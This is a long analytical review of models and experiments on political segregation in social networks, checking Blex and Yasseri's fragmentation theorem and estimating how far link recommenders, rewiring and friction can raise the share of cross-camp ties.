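The cross-cutting share falls when new ties are less often cross-cutting than existing ones, and rises when they are more often so. It stops changing when *x* = 1 − f(*x*). With the square root, that happens at *x* ≈ 0.38 and p ≈ 0.62:

| Cross-cutting share, *x* | Chance that the next tie joins similar people, √*x* | Chance that it is cross-cutting | What happens to *x* |
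|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 | falls |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.33 | falls |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | stays the same |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | rises |

Anyone can repeat this in a spreadsheet that starts with 100 ties, 50 of them cross-cutting. Each row adds 1 to the total and 1 − √*x* to the number of cross-cutting ties, where *x* is the cross-cutting share. When the total reaches 1,000, *x* is about 0.38 and p_t has fallen from 0.71 to 0.62, although according to the theorem it should rise to 1. It falls because people in this model feel less need for similar contacts once they have more of them, much as Schelling's agents stop moving once they are content.

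The main point does not depend on using the square root. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the quantity 1 − f(*x*) falls from some positive number to zero, so it equals *x* exactly once, at a value strictly between 0 and 1. Concavity guarantees that f(*x*) is at least *x*, so this value is at most one half. The model can therefore produce separation, and a lot of it if homophily is strong. With f(*x*) = 0.95 + 0.05*x*, at least 95 per cent of new ties join similar people whatever the state of the network, and *x* settles at just under 5 per cent but never reaches zero.

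The theorem still fails if older ties survive longer, as long as a tie's chance of survival depends only on its age. The current mix is a weighted average of the mixes among new ties at different times, with extra weight on the early ones. If *x* came close to zero, the chance that a new tie was cross-cutting would be close to 1 − f(0), which is well above zero, so *x* could not stay there. If cross-cutting ties also end sooner than similar ties, *x* settles lower. When they last a tenth as long, combining the square root with the earlier formula for tie turnover gives an *x* of about 14 per cent.

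The theorem would be true if p_t depended instead on the share of *similar* ties, *s*, so that p_t = √*s*. At the start *s* is 0.5, so 71 per cent of new ties join similar people. This raises *s*, which raises p_t in turn, and the process stops only when *s* reaches 1. The process is slow, and about 6 per cent of ties are still cross-cutting when the network has grown to a hundred times its original size. In this version people become more likely to add similar contacts as they acquire them, perhaps because they meet new people through the contacts they already have, whereas in the published version they become less likely to.

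### Weak ties and later research

The theorem about weak ties depends on the same process, because weak ties can prevent complete separation only if the camps would separate completely without them.

Other models suggest that a supply of unselective ties can matter a great deal. Abebe and colleagues considered an extreme case with two equal groups, in which people who meet at random connect only if they are similar. However, a share *c* of new ties comes through shared contacts, and there people connect without regard to type. The cross-cutting share stays above zero if *c* is large enough. As before, a contact's contact is in the other group with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), so cross-cutting ties make up 2*cx*(1 − *x*) of new ties. Setting this equal to *x* gives

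*x* = 1 − 1/(2*c*).

So once more than half of new ties come through shared contacts, some cross-cutting ties survive, unless the groups were completely separate to begin with. If three-quarters of new ties come this way, *x* settles at one third.

Asikainen and colleagues assumed that people prefer similar candidates however they meet them, which is less favourable to mixing. Even so, if people accept any dissimilar candidates, the two groups separate completely only when every new tie comes through existing contacts and people accept similar candidates at least twice as readily as dissimilar ones. Their model shares most features of Blex and Yasseri's, including fixed types, a preference for similar people and continual replacement of ties.

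Blex and Yasseri's paper was released online in 2020 and appeared in *The Journal of Mathematical Sociology* in 2022. There seems to be no published critique of its proof. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, cite the paper as one of several models in which homophily drives rewiring, but do not test its proof. In their own simulations, when recommendations strongly favour people with similar opinions, giving a little weight to shared contacts keeps the network connected. These simulations do not directly test the theorem, because opinions in their model change and users accept every recommendation.

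### Checking the rewiring result

The argument about rewiring contains a similar error. At step *t* the network has 1 + *t* ties, so for the platform to hold the cross-cutting share at a target *q*, there must be E_d = (1 + *t*)*q* cross-cutting ties, as in the paper. The chance that the next tie joins similar people is then f(*q*), but the proof uses f(1), as though every tie were already cross-cutting.

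A negative number of ties could be a sign that the platform has been set an impossible task, but only if the equation is right. The correct requirement is modest. Suppose again that no ties end. To keep the share at *q*, the network needs *q* additional cross-cutting ties per step on average. People supply 1 − f(*q*) of these themselves, so the platform has to convert

*q* + f(*q*) − 1

ties per step. Since *q* is at most 1, this is never more than f(*q*), the average number of new ties between similar people. The platform could therefore hit any target by converting some of the new ties and leaving all the old ones alone. To keep half of all ties cross-cutting when f(*x*) = √*x*, it would have to convert about one tie for every five that form, or 29 per cent of new ties between similar people.

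If the platform instead converted a fixed share φ of *all* similar ties at every step, the number of conversions would grow with the network while people still added only one tie per step, so *x* would tend to 1 for any φ above zero. In that case p_t would indeed approach 1, because people with almost no similar contacts would be looking for some.

Rewiring also prevents complete separation in the corrected version of the theorem, where p_t depends on the share of similar ties. Without rewiring, that network separates completely. If the platform converts a tenth of new similar ties into cross-cutting ones, at least a tenth of all new ties are then cross-cutting, so the cross-cutting share *x* cannot settle below 10 per cent. If p_t is the square root of the share of similar ties, *x* settles at 19 per cent.

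### A version of the theorem that is true

Complete separation does follow from the following assumptions:

- People keep ending cross-cutting ties at a steady rate, μ_d, however few they have left.
- Ties between similar people never end.
- Every tie that ends gives way to a tie between similar people.

Cross-cutting ties then disappear and no new ones replace them, so *x* shrinks towards zero. If people end 10 per cent of their cross-cutting ties each month, a network that starts at 50 per cent falls to 14 per cent in a year and to about 1 per cent in three years. These assumptions are stricter than necessary. The balance between old and new ties shows that either of the last two assumptions is enough if aversion never relaxes.

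Now let a platform convert a share φ of similar ties into cross-cutting ones each month. Similar ties make up 1 − *x* of the total, so

change in *x* = φ(1 − *x*) − μ_d*x*.

Gains and losses balance at

*x* = φ/(φ + μ_d).

If the platform converts 1 per cent of similar ties a month while people end 10 per cent of cross-cutting ones, *x* settles at 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. This is low, but it is above zero even under the assumptions most favourable to fragmentation. The table shows the results for other conversion rates, again starting from 50 per cent and with people ending 10 per cent of cross-cutting ties a month.

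| Similar ties converted each month | Cross-cutting share after one year | After three years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 1% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By the third year, the network with 1 per cent rewiring has more than eight times as many cross-cutting ties as the one without. The difference is small in the first year, when the networks still have many of their original cross-cutting ties to lose, so measuring only the early speed of fragmentation could make the effect seem negligible.

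The formula also shows how much rewiring a well-mixed network would require. To keep half of all ties cross-cutting, the platform would have to convert similar ties as fast as people end cross-cutting ones. Each month it would replace one in ten of the ties people had chosen to keep with ties they tend to drop. A real platform would probably lose users long before it ran out of ties to convert, which is a good practical objection to forced rewiring but doesn't show that a mixed network is mathematically impossible.

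### What the authors concede and what they propose

Blex and Yasseri acknowledge several limits, including that their model leaves out influence. It also describes an infinitely large network, and they leave finite ones to future work. In a small network, chance alone can remove the last cross-cutting tie, though a platform that keeps rewiring would soon create another.

They also leave open what they call additive bias, in which the platform adds cross-cutting ties without removing ties between similar people. This is closer to what a link recommender does. In their model with the square root, one extra cross-cutting tie for every four that people form themselves would raise the final share from 38 to 46 per cent.

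Blex's account for general readers is more cautious than the paper's title. Blex calls the model highly abstract and does not claim that real social networks will end up as two homogeneous clusters. Blex says that algorithmic intervention seems to be an ineffective way to deal with the problem, not that it is completely powerless in real life. Blex adds that a follow or a friendship between camps means little if neither person gives the other's opinions any weight. That is a fair point about attitudes, but it applies equally to ties between camps that people form without a platform's help.

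Blex and Yasseri recommend friction instead of rewiring. According to University College Dublin's *Facebook and other social media are not to blame for filter bubbles*, a platform would make it harder to cut a connection merely because of a disagreement. The example is Wikipedia, where people with different opinions have to keep working together, which is said to prevent fragmentation and bring them closer.

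In the balance formula, friction lowers μ_d while rewiring raises φ, and the long-run result depends only on their ratio. Starting from 1 per cent rewiring and 10 per cent cutting, halving the cutting and doubling the rewiring both raise *x* from 9 to 17 per cent. But friction creates no new cross-cutting ties, so under the strict assumptions that make complete separation certain, it only delays that outcome. If people ended 5 per cent of their cross-cutting ties a month instead of 10, the share after three years would be 8 per cent instead of 1, and it would still be falling towards zero. Rewiring, which the authors reject, therefore prevents complete separation in the one setting where the fragmentation theorem is true, while friction, which they prefer, does so only if it stops the cutting altogether.

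Friction might do better if people influence each other, because contacts who stay in touch could come to agree. The Wikipedia example depends partly on this influence, which the model excludes. A platform would also have to distinguish people who leave over a disagreement from people who leave because of abuse, since few would want to make it harder to get away from abuse.

Blex and Yasseri also assume a platform designed only to connect people across camps, whereas commercial feeds commonly rank posts by predicted engagement. Even a correct proof that their platform cannot stop fragmentation would not show that existing platforms do no harm. Blex acknowledges this, warning that current recommender systems may worsen an existing tendency to fragment.

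### An impossibility result about regulation

Avin, Daltrophe and Lotker (2024), in *On the impossibility of breaking the echo chamber effect in social media using regulation*, proved a result that sounds similar but concerns exposure. Their network is fixed, so nobody gains or loses a tie. Users are red or blue, and the question is who sees and reacts to a red user's message. The platform passes the message to the poster's contacts, favouring red ones. Red users who see it may agree and share it, blue users may disagree, and anyone may ignore it.

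A regulator can then add recipients to the message. To protect freedom of expression, it cannot remove any, and to protect privacy, it cannot use anyone's colour in its decisions.

Avin and colleagues describe the outcome with two numbers. The "chamber" is the number of people who react by agreeing or disagreeing, and the "echo" is the share of those people who agree. They compare these numbers with a reference point, made up of the share of red users in the whole population and the number of people who would have reacted without regulation. The echo chamber effect is the distance between the outcome and this reference point, measured with a formula from hyperbolic geometry. They prove that no regulator bound by both restrictions can reduce the effect for every user on every possible network.

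The proof uses a single example, a network of many small islands with no ties between them. Half the islands are entirely red and half are entirely blue. Without regulation, a red message reaches everyone on its own island and nobody else, so everyone who reacts agrees. To lower the echo, the regulator has to send the message to some blue users elsewhere. Because it cannot see colours, it also sends the message to other red islands, where users share it with their neighbours. After each new round of sharing, the regulator has to add more recipients, and the message eventually reaches a fixed fraction of the entire network.

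The result depends heavily on how the distance treats audience size. With a million users on islands of about 28 people and no regulation, 28 people react and all of them agree, which gives an effect of about 5.3. If regulation leads 500,000 people to react, split evenly between agreement and disagreement like the population, the effect rises to about 9.8 because the audience is now far larger than the reference point. Yet most people would say that this regulator had broken the echo chamber. The final formula in the published proof assumes unanimous agreement where the argument allows an even split, but the theorem still holds once this is corrected, because the size of the audience is enough to make the measured effect worse.

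Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the islands look nothing like real networks and that the impossibility may not hold on better-connected ones. They tested a simple rule that respects both restrictions, in which the regulator adds some random recipients whenever the platform picks its own. They used a network of 1,222 American political blogs from 2005, in which about 9 per cent of links crossed between liberals and conservatives. The more random recipients they added, the smaller the effect became. In a sample of 160 blogs, with a platform that passed messages only to contacts of the same colour, adding one random recipient for every two that the platform chose cut the proportion of agreement from 100 to 83 per cent and the effect from 7.23 to 6.44.

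Avin and colleagues' theorem does not support Blex and Yasseri's, because the obstacles are different. Blex and Yasseri's platform knows everyone's camp and can replace ties at will, and the supposed obstacle is that people keep choosing their own side. In Avin and colleagues' model the ties never change, but the regulator may not look at opinions or withhold a post. The ban on looking at opinions does not bind a recommender that can estimate its users' political leanings. Avin and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring platforms to use the private information they hold to reduce echo chambers, though they expect this to be harder to implement and supervise.

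## How far can suggesting contacts across camps change the mix of ties if views stay fixed?

A recommender can substantially raise the share of ties that cross camps by changing whom it suggests, while leaving people free to decline. An even mix is much harder to reach. People accept fewer suggestions from the other camp and probably drop more of the resulting ties, so most suggestions would have to cross camps. The exact proportion depends on how often people accept and keep these ties compared with ties in their own camp, which researchers have measured only in part.

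### A formula for suggestions

The formula for the balance between old and new ties also applies to a link recommender. Suppose that every new tie begins as a suggestion and that a share *s* of suggestions crosses camps. Then

*x*/(1 − *x*) = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] / *w*.

Here *w* is how many times more likely people are to accept a suggested contact from their own camp than one from the other camp, multiplied by how many times faster ties across camps end than ties within a camp.

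If people accept suggestions from their own camp three times as readily as suggestions from the other, and cross-cutting ties end twice as fast as similar ones, *w* is 6. With two equal camps, a recommender that ignores politics makes half of its suggestions across camps. The network then settles at one cross-cutting tie for every six similar ones, so *x* is 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If 80 per cent of suggestions cross, the ratio is 4 to 6 and *x* is 40 per cent. An even mix requires *s*/(1 − *s*) to equal 6, so about 86 per cent of suggestions must cross.

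| *w* | *x* if 20% of suggestions cross | *x* if 50% cross | *x* if 80% cross | Share of suggestions needed for an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 25% | 57% | 75% |
| 6 | 4% | 14% | 40% | 86% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 29% | 91% |

As long as some suggestions cross camps and people accept some of them, *x* stays above zero. But a neutral recommender leaves the network far from evenly mixed unless *w* is close to 1. David Rand, who has run experiments on partisan ties, likewise told MIT News that a platform that wanted more friendships across parties would need an algorithm to "actively counter these psychological predispositions".

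### What weakens the recommender

The formula leaves out ties that form without suggestions, such as when people follow colleagues, relatives or accounts they read about elsewhere. Suppose a user forms two such ties a month, and 10 per cent of them cross camps. The recommender also suggests ten contacts a month, and the user accepts 30 per cent of those from the same camp and 10 per cent of those from another camp. Ties across camps still end twice as fast as ties within a camp.

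If half of the suggestions cross camps, *x* now settles at about 10 per cent instead of 14, and if 80 per cent do, at 17 per cent instead of 40. Even a recommender that suggested only members of the other camp would bring *x* to just 25 per cent. For a user who ignores suggestions, *x* is about 5 per cent whatever the recommender does.

Steering also reduces the recommender's influence. In this example, users accept two suggestions a month when half of the suggestions cross camps, but only one a month when all of them do. A platform that judges its recommender by how many suggestions people accept would conclude that the recommender's performance had halved. If users then stopped paying attention and accepted only 5 per cent of cross-cutting suggestions, the most the recommender could achieve would fall from 25 to 16 per cent.

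### How strongly do people favour their own side?

The best evidence on how ties form comes from experiments on Twitter (now X). In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues created eight human-looking accounts that supported either the Democrats or the Republicans, some more strongly than others. They randomly assigned 842 users to be followed by an account from their own party or the other one, and recorded who followed back. They had planned to reach 6,000 people, but Twitter stopped the accounts from following anyone else after two days.

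Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 13.5), which implies follow-back rates of roughly 14 and 5 per cent. Democrats and Republicans showed about the same preference. How strongly the account displayed its party loyalty made no detectable difference on average.

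The researchers assigned the followers at random, so shared interests or mutual friends cannot explain the result. But following back a stranger differs somewhat from accepting a suggestion, because the stranger has already shown an interest in the user. These strangers also announced their party in their profiles, which many suggested accounts would not do. The users had all retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, so they were more political than most.

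*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) found the same preference in two larger experiments. The second, with 2,003 users in the spring of 2022, included neutral accounts, which had no visible politics. The reported differences imply that about 17 per cent of users followed back an account from their own party, 12 per cent a neutral account and 4.5 per cent an account from the other party. The acceptance ratio of own-party to other-party accounts is therefore nearly 4.

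People might accept more suggested contacts from the other camp if those contacts' profiles did not mention politics. If they accepted them as readily as neutral accounts, the acceptance ratio would fall from nearly 4 to about 1.5. A recommender could, for example, introduce people through a shared hobby. Their politics might still come out in later posts, though, and people might then end some of these ties.

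Martel and colleagues focused mainly on blocking, which stops an account from following or contacting the user and hides its posts. In their first experiment, with 2,010 users in December 2020, users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own, though both rates were low, at roughly 6 and 0.5 per cent. In 2022, about 9 per cent of users blocked an account from the other party, roughly four times the rate for neutral accounts.

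Democrats did more of this selective blocking than Republicans. In 2020 they were 26 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own, compared with about 3 times for Republicans. Martel and colleagues think this was probably because of what the accounts shared. The Republican accounts had retweeted material that scored as less reliable, more slanted and more toxic. When the researchers showed profiles without posts to 606 people, participants were still about three times as likely to block an account from the other party as a neutral one, but Democrats and Republicans no longer differed significantly.

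The figure of 12 is not a suitable value in the formula for the rate at which cross-cutting ties end, because the users were blocking strangers who had just followed them, not contacts they had chosen and kept for a while. People who accept someone from the other camp have already shown some willingness to hear from that person, so those ties may last much longer. Blocking still limits a recommender, because each block permanently removes a possible cross-cutting tie.

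### How much faster do cross-cutting ties end?

There is less evidence on this half of *w*. In *Empirical Models of Social Learning in a Large, Evolving Network*, Bener, Çağlayan and colleagues (2016), two of whom also developed the aversion model described earlier, compared the instant-messaging contact lists of about 300,000 Americans at two dates a month apart. In separate tests, they found some support for the ideas that similar people are more likely to form ties and that dissimilar people are more likely to delete them. However, they measured similarity by tastes in apps and websites, not by politics, so their results do not give a rate for cross-cutting political ties.

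Their data show that a real network may be far from the steady state that the formula assumes. In that month, users formed 1.1 million ties and removed 426,000. When the number of ties grows at a steady rate *g*, the ratio of lifetimes μ_d/μ_s in the formula becomes (μ_d + *g*)/(μ_s + *g*), which is closer to 1. Suppose that 4 per cent of cross-cutting ties and 2 per cent of similar ones end each month, while the total grows by 4 per cent. The ratio is then 8/6 instead of 2. With an acceptance ratio of 3, *w* falls from 6 to 4, and a neutral recommender gives an *x* of 20 per cent instead of 14 per cent. It is therefore easier to raise the share of cross-cutting ties on a young, growing platform than on a mature one.

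Another way to estimate *w* is to start from a network that has already formed. Asikainen and colleagues fitted their model to links between American political blogs, assuming that ties end at random and that any preference for one's own side therefore affects only the choice of new ties. If bloggers had found one another at random, they would have had to favour their own side by about 10 to 1 to produce the observed links. If they had found one another only through existing links, about 2 to 1 would have been enough. The resulting range for *w*, 2 to 10, includes the assumed value of 6, but also values that would make a recommender's task much easier or much harder.

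### An experiment with reputations

The value of *w* can depend on what people know about each other, as Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed (2023) showed in *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members*. In an online experiment, they placed 1,073 Democrats and Republicans in 40 networks. In each round, participants decided how much to send to each of their contacts, up to 50 units. The recipient got double the amount, so everyone did best if all were generous, but each person could gain by keeping their units.

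Every four rounds, participants could cut one tie and propose a new one. Anyone could cut a tie alone, but a new tie needed the other person's consent. Participants saw a score for how generous others had been in recent rounds, and the researchers varied what it covered:

- In the control networks, participants saw a general score but nobody's party.
- In a second set, they saw the party and a general score.
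- In a third set, they saw the party and a score for generosity towards the person's own party only.
- In the last set, they saw the party and two scores, one for each party.

When participants could see each other's party, they sent more units to members of their own party in the first eight rounds. The difference was about 5 units when the score covered only behaviour within the party, 2.6 units with a general score, and 1.4 units with two separate scores.

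Ties followed the same pattern. When scores covered only behaviour within the party, a contact from the other party had to give 14.4 units more than one from the participant's own party to be equally likely to be kept. The odds of choosing a given person for a new tie were about 4.2 times as high if that person belonged to the participant's own party. With separate scores for each party, that ratio was 2.6, and participants cut fewer ties of any kind.

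By the end, the networks with a general score or a within-party score had become clearly segregated, averaging 0.32 and 0.36 on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance. The networks with separate scores averaged 0.08 and the control networks −0.07, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with only 40 networks in total, the experiment could easily have missed a modest remaining effect.

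Simpson and colleagues also found that whether people accepted a proposed tie depended on the proposer's reputation and not detectably on party. This is a more hopeful result than the follow-backs on Twitter. But participants could earn money from any generous partner, and the scores showed exactly how generous each person had been. A platform has no such objective measure of how someone treats the other side, and users might manipulate whatever measure it chose.

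### Suggesting friends of friends

So far, the platform has set the share *s* directly. But if a recommender suggests friends of friends, *s* depends on the ties people already have.

In *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, Kossinets and Watts (2009) followed the e-mails of 30,396 people at a large American university for a year. They counted two people as tied if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. About 60 per cent of new ties joined people who already shared a contact. People who shared a contact were roughly 30 times as likely to form a tie as people one step further apart in the network.

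Similarity here is the number of traits two people shared out of six, including age, gender and academic field. Among all pairs, those who shared all six traits were about 50 times as likely to form a tie as those who shared none. Among pairs with a mutual contact, the ratio was only about four to one. Among people who received many of the same group e-mails, similarity made almost no difference.

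Much of the sorting had therefore happened before anyone chose a new contact. Pairs with all six traits in common were 14 times as likely to acquire a mutual contact as pairs with none. Kossinets and Watts concluded that the effect of a modest preference for similar people can build up over many rounds of choices, because each round narrows who is available in the next.

A recommender therefore faces a trade-off in suggesting friends of friends instead of strangers, because fewer of them are from the other camp but people may be more willing to accept those who are. In the earlier network of two equal camps, 20 per cent of ties are cross-cutting and 32 per cent of friends of friends are in the other camp. If people accept friends of friends from their own camp only 1.5 times as readily as those from the other, 24 per cent of the new ties will be cross-cutting. If the recommender instead suggests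 strangers at random, and people accept those from their own camp three times as readily, the share will be 25 per cent. The figure of 1.5 is only an illustration, because the e-mail data do not show whether political differences matter less among friends of friends, as differences in age and field do.

If they don't fade, relying on friends of friends greatly lowers *x*, even when the recommender also suggests some strangers. If *w* is 6 for everyone and all suggestions are random strangers, *x* settles at 14 per cent. If four in five suggestions are friends of friends and the rest are random strangers, it settles at just under 3 per cent. Replacing those strangers with people from the other camp raises *x* only to about 7 per cent.

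When suggestions depend on existing ties, the starting mix of ties can also affect the final mix. For some settings, Asikainen and colleagues' model has more than one stable state, and which one the network reaches depends on where it started. They conclude that attempts to reduce segregation should come early, because a network that has settled is harder to change. With a fixed *s*, the starting mix has no effect.

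Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ties between friends of friends. Their simulated networks grow to 5,000 people, a fifth of whom belong to a minority. Each newcomer forms three ties. The first can be with anyone, and each of the other two can be with anyone or with a friend of a friend. In some versions newcomers prefer their own group for every tie, while in others they ignore group membership when choosing among friends of friends.

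When newcomers ignored group membership in choosing among friends of friends, forming more ties this way made a segregated network more mixed, which agrees with what Abebe and colleagues proved. When newcomers favoured their own group among friends of friends as well, segregation stayed about the same however many ties formed this way. This surprised Bachmann and colleagues, because Asikainen and colleagues' model had led them to expect that more of these ties would amplify segregation.

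The models differ in ways that might explain the disagreement. Ties in Bachmann and colleagues' model never end, so people cannot keep replacing old contacts with more similar ones. Their groups are also unequal in size, whereas Asikainen and colleagues reported amplification for groups of comparable size. When Bachmann and colleagues fitted their model to gender differences in scientific collaboration and citation, the version that fit best was one in which people were also biased when choosing among friends of friends. This is a reason not to rely on the version without that bias, in which ties to friends of friends reduce segregation.

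### What do real recommenders suggest?

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" system during the 2022 American midterm elections. They created 20 accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate. Twice a day, half of the accounts followed everyone the recommender suggested. The other half instead followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also examined 928 real followers of the same candidates. The table shows the share of followed accounts that leaned towards the candidate's side.

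| How the account found people to follow | Started with a Democrat | Started with a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions | 41% | 20% |
| Retweets by existing contacts | 51% | 79% |
| Real followers' own choices | 47% | 43% |

Twitter's suggestions produced the least one-sided networks, especially for accounts that started with a Republican. Two of these ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. The recommended accounts were politically more varied than those found through retweets, even though they were more tightly connected with each other, which can look like an echo chamber on a network diagram.

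Duskin and colleagues also report that the recommender raised the proportion of cross-party ties, but their evidence is weaker. They classified accounts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In five of the six groups, their index of cross-party ties equals the figure one gets by counting every account outside the candidate's side, including neutral ones. An account that followed film stars and football clubs would score highly even with no contacts in the other camp.

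Twitter's "Who to Follow" recommender may have diluted users' political contacts with celebrities rather than connecting users with opponents. The accounts it recommended typically had hundreds of thousands of followers, compared with tens of thousands for those found through retweets. Earlier research that Duskin and colleagues cite found that the feature helped popular accounts most when Twitter introduced it in 2010.

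The audit comes close to measuring what the recommender offers, because the test accounts accepted every suggestion. It does not measure which suggestions real users would have accepted, and accounts that like and share posts might have received different ones. Each account also started from a single politician, so chance in the first few suggestions could have a large effect. One of the accounts that relied on suggestions was suspended, which left only four in the Democratic group.

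Twitter has changed a great deal since 2022, so these numbers may not describe X today. According to X's *Account Recommendations*, the company personalises its suggestions, but people in the European Union can choose unpersonalised ones. That option might weaken the influence of existing ties on *s*, but it would not counteract users' own preferences. Ties also determine only part of what people see on X. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) report that about half of the posts in users' timelines come from accounts they do not follow.

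### More suggestions or more friction?

A platform can change the mix by suggesting more contacts across camps or by making cross-cutting ties harder to end. In the earlier example, the acceptance ratio is 3, cross-cutting ties end twice as fast, and suggestions are split evenly, which gives an *x* of 14 per cent. Raising the share of cross-cutting suggestions from one half to two thirds brings *x* to 25 per cent. Making cross-cutting ties last as long as ties within a camp has the same effect.

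Friction has the advantage of working on all ties, including those that people form without the recommender. In the earlier example of a user who forms two ties a month without help, making the two kinds of tie last equally long raises *x* from about 10 to 17 per cent. The recommender would have to increase its share of cross-cutting suggestions from 50 to 80 per cent to raise *x* by the same amount. Making both changes brings *x* to 29 per cent.

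But friction can't make up for people's reluctance to form cross-cutting ties. Even when the two kinds of tie last equally long, an acceptance ratio of 3 keeps *x* at 25 per cent if suggestions are evenly split. Raising *x* further would require making cross-cutting ties last longer than similar ones. The friction also has to be selective, because making every tie twice as hard to end leaves the ratio of lifetimes the same and only slows changes in the network.

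Both methods take years. If 2 per cent of similar ties and 4 per cent of cross-cutting ties end each month, a recommender that switches to 86 per cent cross-cutting suggestions would take a little over two years to close half the gap to an even mix. Friction that cuts the monthly loss of cross-cutting ties from 4 per cent to 2 would take nearly three years to close half the gap to the lower cross-cutting share it eventually produces.

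No experiment here has tested friction directly. Martel and colleagues point out that blocking on Twitter already took more steps than following back, yet some users still blocked. Of the 96 people in their surveys who had blocked an account, 27 per cent said they never wanted to see what it posted, which was the most common reason. Only 5 per cent said they did not want the account to see their own posts. If blocking became harder, some of these people might mute the account instead. The tie would still count towards *x*, but the user would no longer see the account's posts.

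## What happens when people leave whole communities or platforms?

When people leave a whole forum instead of dropping single contacts, the cascades of Schelling's model can return, because each departure changes the mix for everyone who stays. How far the sorting goes depends on how sharply people react to disagreement, and the limited evidence from real forums suggests they react fairly mildly. A recommender also cannot connect people who no longer use its platform. In the United States, this is a serious limit on small partisan platforms but a minor one on the large platforms that most people still use.

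### How one departure leads to another

When someone quits a forum, everyone from their camp who stays loses a like-minded member, whereas cutting a tie to the other camp takes no like-minded contact away from anyone. Suppose a forum has 60 As and 40 Bs, and ten Bs leave. The Bs' share falls from 40 to 33 per cent, so the remaining Bs have more reason to leave. Neighbourhoods tip in the same way in Schelling's bounded-neighbourhood model.

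Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, drew this contrast between groups and networks. He argued that networks of followers are unlikely to become more homogeneous than their users want, because people would have to abandon whole regions of the network at once. The final version of his group model appears in Törnberg (2026), *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*. It works like this:

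1. Scatter 2,000 agents at random over 20 communities. Each agent holds one of two opinions and never changes it.
2. Pick an agent at random and let it meet ten random members of its community.
3. Work out *f*, the share of those ten who hold the agent's opinion.
4. If *f* is at or below a limit, θ, the agent moves to another community at random, knowing nothing about who is there. Otherwise it stays.
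5. Repeat for 50 steps of 2,000 turns each, so that every agent gets about one turn per step.

With a very low θ, the communities stayed mixed. Segregation rose steeply near θ = 0.1 and soon became almost complete. At θ = 0.2, the communities segregated in only a few steps. The pattern was much the same with 1,000 to 8,000 agents and 10 to 80 communities.

Törnberg compares a θ of 0.1 with a figure of about 0.3 for Schelling's grid and concludes that online communities segregate under much weaker demands. But θ is the largest share of similar contacts at which an agent still leaves. An agent with ten contacts and a θ of 0.1 leaves if it meets one similar agent or none, so it needs at least two to stay. Its tolerance threshold, the smallest share at which it stays, is therefore 0.2, which is below Schelling's figure but closer to it than Törnberg's comparison suggests.

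The article defines its segregation index as the chance that two members who meet share an opinion, but describes a value of 0 as full mixing. Under that definition, full mixing of two equal camps would give about 0.5. The 2025 preprint used the chance that they *disagree*, which is correctly 0 for complete sorting and 0.5 for full mixing.

### Why segregation appears near 0.1

In an evenly mixed community, each contact is equally likely to be similar or dissimilar, so ten contacts can turn out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. One of these has no similar contacts, and ten have exactly one. If an agent leaves only when it has no similar contacts, its chance of leaving on any turn is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. If it also leaves when it has exactly one, the chance is 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent. The rule changes from the first to the second when θ reaches 0.1.

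A small imbalance then makes a large difference to who leaves. The table shows the chance of leaving per turn when agents need at least two similar contacts.

| Split of the community | Member of the smaller camp | Member of the larger camp |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 60:40 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 70:30 | 15% | 0.01% |
| 80:20 | 38% | less than 0.001% |

Random arrivals pull the other way, because they come from both camps. To see which effect wins, let *e*(*p*) be the chance that an agent leaves when a share *p* of its community agrees with it. If a community leans slightly towards one camp, the lean grows in each step by a proportion of roughly

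−*e*′(½)/2 − *e*(½).

The first term measures how much extra departures from the smaller camp increase the lean, and the second measures how much arrivals dilute it. When agents need two similar contacts, the lean grows by 90/1,024 − 11/1,024, or about 8 per cent, a step and doubles in roughly nine steps. When they need only one, it grows by 10/1,024 − 1/1,024, or 0.9 per cent, a step and takes about 80 steps to double.

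The simulation ran for 50 steps, long enough for the first process to sort the communities but not for the second, which would need several hundred. So the change near 0.1 is mostly a change in how fast the communities segregate. Agents who leave only when they meet nobody like themselves should eventually segregate too. Törnberg acknowledges that the model does not necessarily settle within 50 steps.

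### Can personalisation keep a community mixed?

Törnberg then added a filter that makes a share *b* of each agent's ten contacts like-minded and leaves the rest random. The filter itself changes whom agents meet, not who belongs to the community. At θ = 0.1, stronger filtering sharply reduced segregation, both in the communities' membership and in what agents saw. He concluded that "filter bubbles", which many people blame for echo chambers, might sometimes hold mixed communities together, and that pushing people towards opposing views could drive them out.

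This result follows almost directly from the exit rule. At θ = 0.1, an agent leaves only if it has fewer than two similar contacts. If the filter guarantees two similar contacts out of ten, no agent leaves, and the communities keep the random mix they started with. If it guarantees only one, an agent leaves when the other nine are all dissimilar, which happens once in 512 turns in an evenly split community. A small lean toward one side then grows by 1.6 per cent a step, compared with 8 per cent without the filter.

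Once nobody leaves, more filtering only narrows what people see. In a community split evenly between the two camps, 60 per cent of contacts are like-minded when *b* is 0.2, and 75 per cent when it is 0.5. When *b* is 1, nobody meets anyone from the other camp, even though the community is still evenly mixed.

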